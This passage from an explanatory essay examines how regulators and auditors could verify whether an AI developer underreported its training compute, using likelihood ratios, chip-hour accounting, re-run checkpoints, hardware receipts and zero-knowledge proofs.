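An auditor therefore needs the developer's records to prove the developer wrong, unless the developer has already made a statement the auditor can hold it to, such as a public claim that it trained the model on this cluster for these 60 days. The auditor can also ask for the average utilization before revealing what the logs show. An answer of 40% would imply 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so either that answer or the reported figure must be wrong. An answer of 11% would fit the reported figure, and the auditor could then ask for logs of how many tokens the model processed each hour.

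A developer might refuse to hand over such logs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points to nuclear non-proliferation, where inspectors could presume that a party refusing to cooperate has broken the rules, and suggests that an agreement could also make refusal itself a violation. Either rule would give the developer a reason to cooperate, but penalizing a refusal wouldn't show how much compute went into the model.

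### How a gap changes the odds

Most evidence falls short of making an honest report impossible. It can still count against the developer if underreporting makes it more probable than honesty does. The likelihood ratio measures this:

Likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if the developer underreported / probability of the evidence if the developer was honest

The odds of underreporting after seeing the evidence are the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio. Suppose an auditor starts with a 5% probability of underreporting, or odds of 1 to 19. A ratio of 10 would raise the odds to 10 to 19, a probability of about 34%, while a ratio of 1 would leave the probability at 5%, however large the gap.

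The probabilities here are invented, since nobody has a set of reports known to be true or false. Suppose 30% of honest developers with a rental like this would report between 5% and 10% of the ceiling. If 30% of underreporters would too, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a report of 7% of the ceiling is not evidence for or against underreporting.

A good reason to expect a ratio near 1 is that a dishonest developer can read the same estimates of utilization and final-run shares as the auditor, then report a figure in the normal range. Honest figures vary with how each project went. If dishonest developers imitated the full spread of those figures, the ratio would be exactly 1 for every possible gap.

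A bigger gap isn't necessarily more suspicious. Some honest developers rent a large cluster mainly to serve users and also train one small model on it, and that training might use only 0.5% of the ceiling. A dishonest developer would probably avoid reporting such a conspicuously low figure. If 10% of honest developers but only 2% of underreporters would report so little, the likelihood ratio for underreporting is 0.2, and the very large gap is evidence of honesty.

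The reported 9 × 10^24 is only 10% below the EU's threshold, which may be a separate reason for suspicion. A developer that hides compute to avoid the EU's extra duties has to report less than 10^25. If half of all underreporters but only 5% of honest developers reported between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25, a report in that range would be 10 times as likely from an underreporter as from an honest developer. However, honest developers can avoid the same duties by planning a model that stays just below the threshold. If a quarter of them did so, the ratio would be 2, and a 5% suspicion of underreporting would rise to only about 10%. This evidence would be just as strong without any cloud records.

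The records help by limiting which figures look normal. If the auditor has only the bill, the developer can report 9 × 10^24 and still be in the middle of the range. Once the auditor knows about the 60-day job and what it trained, any figure below the threshold implies average utilization below 12%, so the developer can no longer claim both a small model and an efficient cluster. If 2% of honest runs of this size had utilization that low, and half of the underreporters in this position reported a figure below the threshold anyway, the likelihood ratio would be 25. A 5% suspicion of underreporting would then rise to 57%.

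That is enough to justify an investigation but not a finding of guilt. A regulator that examined 100 honest runs would expect to find two with utilization this low. The auditor can multiply the ratios for several pieces of evidence only if the pieces are independent. Low power use and low tensor activity on the same chips, for example, mostly reflect the same fact.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists possible responses to ambiguous findings: requesting clarification, investigating the suspicious site or activity more closely, carrying out more intrusive checks, and, in extreme cases, ordering the chips to be switched off. In the example, the obvious first step is to ask why utilization was so low. A developer with an old network or repeated hardware faults should have records of them.

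The list also includes partial penalties, so that nobody can build up a large violation from many ambiguous small ones. Such penalties may deter a state that is testing the limits of a treaty. But if companies were penalized at 57% suspicion, 43% of those penalized would have done nothing wrong.

### Making the developer account for every hour

A different approach is the stricter form of compute accounting, in which the developer has to explain what all the rented chips were doing. The auditor then doesn't have to find a floor for the reported model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives three ways to calculate what the declared work explains:

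| Method | What the verifier measures | What the declared work explains |
|---|---|---|
| Assume efficient work | Active chip-hours | Declared operations / (peak operations per hour × assumed utilization) |
| Estimate executed operations | Operations inferred from power and other readings | Declared operations × (hardware utilization / utilization) |
| Match physical signatures | Active chip-hours | Chip-hours whose power or traffic pattern fits a verified job |

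Declared operations are those the model's mathematics requires. The verifier assumes a high model utilization in the first method and a low ratio of hardware utilization to model utilization in the second. Both choices prevent a developer from claiming that its declared work needed more capacity than it did.

#### Assuming efficient work

An H100 can perform 3.56 × 10^18 operations in an hour at 16 bits. If the verifier assumes 50% utilization, the reported model explains:

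9 × 10^24 / (3.56 × 10^18 × 0.5) ≈ 5.1 million chip-hours

The bill is for 35.4 million, so other verified work or idle time has to explain about 30.3 million.

The figures for Llama 3.1 405B showed that an honest developer could fail this test. Suppose the chips worked for 90% of the rented time, or 31.9 million hours, and the developer declares all of that work accurately. At 40% utilization, the work comes to 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The test assumes 50% utilization, at which that work would take only 25.5 million hours. The other 6.4 million hours would be unexplained, enough for another 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP at 50% utilization.

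The unexplained capacity depends on how far the verifier's assumption is from the truth:

Unexplained operations = active hours × peak operations per hour × (assumed utilization − actual utilization)

To rule out a separate hidden model above the EU's threshold, the verifier's assumed utilization has to be within 8.8 percentage points of the developer's actual average. To rule out that the reported model crossed the threshold, it has to be within about 0.9 points, because that model would need only another 10^24 FLOP to get there. No published method predicts utilization that precisely, and developers have disagreed by more than that about how to count the operations in a single run.

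#### Estimating executed operations

With this method, the verifier doesn't have to guess how efficiently the work ran, but it needs a reliable count of the operations the chips executed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests measuring power throughout the period and multiplying the total energy used by the number of operations the chip performs per unit of energy. But operations per unit of energy can vary by a factor of two on the same chip, even for 16-bit matrix multiplication alone.

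The verifier may therefore get only a set of possible operation counts, such as one if the chip was training and another if it was serving users. A dishonest developer can use this ambiguity to underreport. Suppose one server could have done either 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B with the energy it used, and another could have done 200 of A or 100 of B. The developer can claim that the first server did A and the second did B, for 100 operations of each, when the servers actually did 200 of each. The report's solution is to reject combinations of claims that would have been needlessly inefficient, such as this one.

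Repeated operations can also create a gap. If the developer's 4.5 × 10^25 required operations were all training and its software repeated every forward pass, the chips executed 6 × 10^25 operations. A verifier who allows no repeats would treat 1.5 × 10^25 of them as unexplained. Allowing one repeat for every three required operations would remove the gap for an honest developer, but another developer could avoid repeats and use the allowance to hide training. The method suits serving better, because chips that run a finished model normally don't repeat operations.

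#### Matching physical signatures

The verifier can also run a declared job on similar, trusted hardware, record its pattern of power use or network traffic, and count the hours in which the customer's chips showed the same pattern. This avoids assumptions about utilization, but it would fail if a developer could finish the job in fewer hours while keeping the pattern, for example by stretching out the signals. The report treats this as an open question that researchers should test.

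### Why unexplained hours don't prove underreporting

If the developer can't explain 6.4 million chip-hours, those hours may have gone into the reported model, but they may also have gone into debugging, another model or work whose records the developer deleted. A regulator could make incomplete records a violation, which might deter underreporting. The penalty would still be for bad record-keeping, since nothing connects the unexplained hours to the reported figure.

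A complete account doesn't prove that the developer reported honestly either. Petrie and Aarne warn that a developer could declare parts of one large training run as several unrelated runs. In the example, the developer could train a single model with 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP and declare five models with 9 × 10^24 each. Every operation would have an explanation, and each declared model would be below the threshold. To catch this, the verifier has to check which weights each run started from, because four of the five would have started from the weights the previous run produced.

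Full accounting makes lying harder because the developer can't leave part of its rental unexplained, as it could if the verifier had only a bill. It has to invent work that fits the dates, the chips and the measurements, and then produce data and saved models to support it. It also has little spare capacity for creating convincing fakes, because the verifier is counting the chip-hours they would take.

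### Cost and confidentiality

Reaching this certainty requires access to almost everything the developer does. Its other work may include unreleased models, research ideas and conversations with users. Some AI companies promise not to keep business customers' data, so there would be no data from those customers to check.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that keeping users' prompts for later checks would add about 0.01% or less to the cost of processing them. To protect users, the developer could keep the data for only a few days or store a random sample, and large customers could hold their own logs. But short storage periods suit inspectors who check a data centre continuously. If a regulator questioned a model's training compute a year later, the developer would already have deleted the evidence.

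A narrower rule would also be less intrusive. If the regulator cares only about training, it doesn't need to know what users asked, as long as it can confirm that the serving chips weren't used for training. Suppose 70% of the hours in the example were on small groups of chips with connections too slow for joint training. The developer would have to account in detail for only the other 10.6 million hours. Training the reported model at 50% utilization would have used 5.1 million of them. The remaining 5.5 million could still have taken the model over the threshold, but the developer could keep most of its business private.

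The checking equipment also costs money. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept a system only if it costs less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. That expense may be reasonable for a treaty between rival states. For a dispute about one company's figure, it seems excessive to examine 35.4 million chip-hours when the reported run accounts for only 5.1 million, and a regulator would do better to check the training run itself.

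### Proving the figure directly

#### Re-running samples of the training

A developer that keeps its training data, settings and checkpoints (saved copies of the model made during training) can let an auditor repeat parts of the run. The auditor picks two consecutive checkpoints at random and repeats the declared training from the earlier one to see whether it produces the later one. After enough successful checks, the auditor can calculate the number of operations from the declared model and data.

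Random checks are good at finding widespread fakery. If 1% of the declared steps are false, 1,000 random checks will miss all of them less than once in 20,000 attempts. But a developer can underreport without declaring any false steps. It can leave out the first four-fifths of the training and present the partly trained model as the starting point, and every remaining step will pass. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore lists further conditions, such as proof that the starting weights were random and that the model never changed abruptly between checkpoints. It notes that these methods have had only limited testing, and that some of them don't work for reinforcement learning, where the model creates its own training data as it goes.

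Cankaya stresses that a failed check doesn't show whether the developer cheated, a cosmic ray flipped a bit or the auditor's software made a mistake. Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand to learn how often innocent errors occur, and agreeing on a procedure for investigating mismatches that such errors don't explain. In this design, devices on the network record hashes, which are short codes that don't reveal the data but would change if the data were altered. The developer later supplies the data behind a random selection of hashes to an isolated computer at the developer's site, and only an agreed result leaves the building.

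In November 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that developers could start keeping the necessary registry of their chips' work within a year, but that a way to re-run samples of that work would take one to five years to develop. Much of the difficulty was building a data centre that rival states would both trust. A domestic regulator has an easier task, because the developer only has to trust the regulator or an auditor it appoints.

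#### Receipts from the hardware

The secure processors that Petrie and Aarne propose would count operations and pass the counts along with the data. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes how the processors could combine these counts into a signed receipt showing only that a model took less than a certain number of operations. The developer in the example could show a receipt for "less than 10^25 FLOP" without revealing its exact total, its code or its data. This would be much stronger evidence than an explanation for the gap, because it would cover the operations that went into the model instead of those run on the rented chips.

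The count is still only an upper bound, so a receipt can clear a developer but can't by itself convict one.

No such receipts exist for today's rentals. Petrie and Aarne outline a research programme costing $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for its parts add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not including the work of combining them into a working system. The programme covers more than counting operations, so a simpler counter might be ready sooner. They think the tamper-evident enclosure needed to protect the processor could be in use within one to three years.

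#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. Earlier analyses judged the technique far too slow for large training runs. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), argue that it becomes practical if the proof covers random samples instead of every calculation. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of its model design, data and starting weights, along with a maximum number of operations. It then publishes further hashes as training proceeds, while independent devices record the traffic between computers. Every proof includes a running total, which must stay below the declared maximum:

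Total after this step = total after the previous step + operations in this step

The design has a separate check for each obvious way to exceed the declared compute. A larger model would have weights of the wrong shape, and extra training steps would cause more network exchanges than declared. Extra data would fail a comparison with the published hashes. Using five times as much data as declared would account for the difference between 9 × 10^24 and 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer did this, 80% of random checks would fail, so three checks would catch it more than 99% of the time.

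Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their method would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of training and that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months. They haven't measured the cost of the complete system, and they list 13 open problems. The riskiest is that nobody has yet produced the kind of proof the method needs for the backward pass, which calculates how to change the parameters, in a model with even a million parameters. If that turns out to be impossible, they would have to redesign the method.

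The proposal also covers only pre-training of dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. It leaves out mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and training across several data centres, so it would miss much of what developers now do. It does not yet prove that the starting weights were untrained, the same loophole a developer could use when an auditor re-runs samples.

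Receipts and zero-knowledge proofs require preparation before training starts. For a model that already exists, only re-running samples is possible, and only if the developer kept its checkpoints, data and settings.
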